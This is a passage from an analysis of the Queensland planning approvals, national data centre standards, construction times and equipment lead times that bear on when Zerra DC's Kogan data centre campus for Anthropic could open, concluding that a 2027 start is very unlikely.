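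This is a worrying precedent for Zerra DC, because the minister, the council and the legal powers are all the same. A year of studies like Cubico's would harm the project far more than the cost of a benefit agreement, which would probably not be an obstacle. The Western Downs council signed its first such agreement in April 2026, under which the 800 MW Goombi wind project will pay A$30 million over 35 years. At the same rate per megawatt, the Kogan campus would pay A$54 million, or roughly 16 days' rent on the first hall at the price Anthropic agreed in Kentucky.

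The comparison is limited because Crisafulli's government is sceptical of wind power and had repealed the state's renewable targets, whereas the premier personally promoted the Anthropic deal. Renew Economy, which is sympathetic to the renewable industry, thought Bleijie's cancellation of Moonlight Range seemed political. Bleijie has no comparable motive to block a data centre that his own leader announced.

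The three wind farms in the January 2025 order also went through a different procedure, code assessment, which involved no public notification. Bleijie gave that as one of his reasons for intervening. People near Kogan have already had their chance to comment, so the government could reasonably require Zerra DC to add a social impact study to its existing application without starting again.

The January 2025 order also resembles the Kogan stay more closely than Cubico's call-ins do, and it ended more mildly. Bleijie stopped decisions on the wind farms for four months to consider how the state should assess them. Queensland Government's *Minister's directions and notices* shows that he ended two of the stays early. On 5 March he ordered a decision on the Bungaban project within 20 business days (Queensland Government Gazette, 2025), and on 4 April he gave officials 26 business days to decide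 on Wongalee. His report to the Queensland Parliament covers both orders. The government's list of directions and notices, last updated in mid-April 2025, has no such order for the third project, Theodore.

So a stay can lead to a quick decision. The state has also protected pending applications from new rules, most recently on 11 September 2026, when Mondaq's *Planning Regulation Amended* reported that undecided applications would continue under the previous version. But many of those changes removed requirements, so keeping developers under the old rules did little to help them. Queensland has tended to apply heavy new duties even to projects already awaiting a decision.

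A pause with added requirements seems the most likely outcome for Kogan. It would let Bleijie show he had listened to the district and spare the premier the embarrassment of sending his own flagship project back to the start.

### The national standards

The federal government plans national standards on energy, water and siting from 2027. The New Daily's *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres* (2026) described a plan in August to keep data centres away from homes, schools and prime agricultural land, and off sites that could be used for housing. Operators would also have to minimise water use and add more renewable energy to the grid than they take.

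Kogan should pass the siting test more easily than most projects in Sydney or Melbourne. Land beside the Braemar power stations is unlikely to be wanted for housing, and a feedlot in an industrial area is unlikely to count as prime cropland, though that depends on the definition. Finished halls that use sealed cooling loops should have little difficulty meeting the water standard. The renewable requirement is the expensive one, and its start date and exemptions are still undecided.

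Queensland may also fight the standards. *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state opposed most of them in July. By late August the federal government was preparing to legislate anyway. In *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules*, Stanciuc (2026) thought this would raise constitutional questions. The federal parliament has no general power over land planning, but it can regulate companies, and every large data centre belongs to one. A court challenge would be more likely to leave developers uncertain for a year or two than to free them from the rules.

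The national standards matter less to the opening date than the state's, because they would mainly affect how Zerra DC buys power and what it pays. However, lenders may want to see the final standards before they commit billions of dollars to a building that must comply with them.

### Laying the steps end to end

Zerra DC's application allows four to six years to build the campus, or 12 to 18 months for each of the four halls if the time is divided evenly. That is a fair range for a fast developer, although the halls could overlap, and the first would probably take longest because it needs the roads, the workers' village and the main substation.

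The table adds those building times to four possible routes through the planning system. In the second row, the council takes a full 35 business days after the stay, to 22 April, and issues its decision within a week. Submitters then have 20 business days to appeal, according to LawRight's *Actions in Respect of Planning and Environment*, so the approval would normally take effect around the start of June. In the third row, an appeal takes a year. In the fourth, a social impact study like Cubico's takes a year and a new assessment takes six months.

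| Route | Permission in force | First hall after 12 months' building | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-in, with approval by the end of April 2027 | May 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| Council approval, no appeal | June 2027 | June 2028 | December 2028 |
| Council approval, then a one-year appeal | June 2028 | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| Fresh application under new state rules | September 2028 | September 2029 | March 2030 |

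None of these routes produces a finished hall in 2027. The second also looks optimistic, because it depends on none of the more than 600 submitters, some of them backed by experienced campaign groups, appealing before the deadline. An appeal normally keeps an approval from taking effect until the case ends, although the court can allow some work to start sooner.

AirTrunk's claim that it can plan and build a major data centre in 24 months leads to a similar date. Counting 24 months from when Zerra DC lodged its application gives August 2028, or November if the stay adds three months. AirTrunk has built many such centres, mostly in or near large cities with plenty of contractors. Zerra DC has a shorter record and would have to house its builders on a former feedlot.

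American developers have gone faster. At Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe began building a campus for OpenAI and Oracle in June 2024, and the first servers arrived about a year later. The first two buildings had a combined capacity of just over 200 MW. Elon Musk's xAI said it took only 122 days to get its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, running, but it used an empty factory, which Kogan does not have, and brought in mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. Even at Abilene's pace, Zerra DC would have needed its permission by the end of 2026 to open in 2027.

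Equipment could cause a separate delay. In recent years, buyers of the largest transformers have often waited two years or more. If Zerra DC had ordered transformers for the first 540 MVA substation on the day Anthropic signed, a two-year wait would end in September 2028. Zerra DC may have reserved places in manufacturers' queues earlier, as large developers often do, but it has not announced any reservations for transformers, generators, chillers or switchgear.

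### What a 2027 start would take

Opening in 2027 does not have to mean a complete hall. A section with 20 or 30 MW of computers would count. To have even that running by the end of December 2027, the companies would need most of the following:

1. Bleijie ends the stay early, as he did for Bungaban after less than seven weeks. On the same timetable, he would order a decision on Kogan in mid-January and the council would vote by mid-February.
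2. Nobody appeals, or a call-in removes the right to do so.
3. The state's new framework leaves the application alone, or asks only for work that Zerra DC can do while it builds.
4. Chalmers approves the lease and lenders release money within weeks of the permit.
5. The consortium has already ordered the critical equipment at its own risk.
6. Powerlink agrees to a small early supply, perhaps through a temporary transformer, while it finishes the main connection.
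7. Contractors bring in factory-built sections and open one corner of the hall while they work on the rest.

With the first two steps alone, permission would take effect around mid-March, leaving nine and a half months for construction. A specialist contractor might build a small section in that time. But each step depends on a different organisation, and several have no reason to hurry. Bleijie's framework is unfinished, and the mayor has just told voters that he wants the right questions asked before a decision. Kogan could have some machines in December 2027, but that is very unlikely, and a full 360 MW hall by then is close to impossible.

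Late 2028 is a more realistic target for the first hall if the state wants the project to proceed and no appeal delays it. An appeal or a new application would push the first hall to 2029 or 2030. Kogan can no longer supply any significant part of the gigawatt that Anthropic wanted in use by the end of 2027. If construction began in mid-2027 and took the four to six years given in the application, the fourth hall would be finished between 2031 and 2033.
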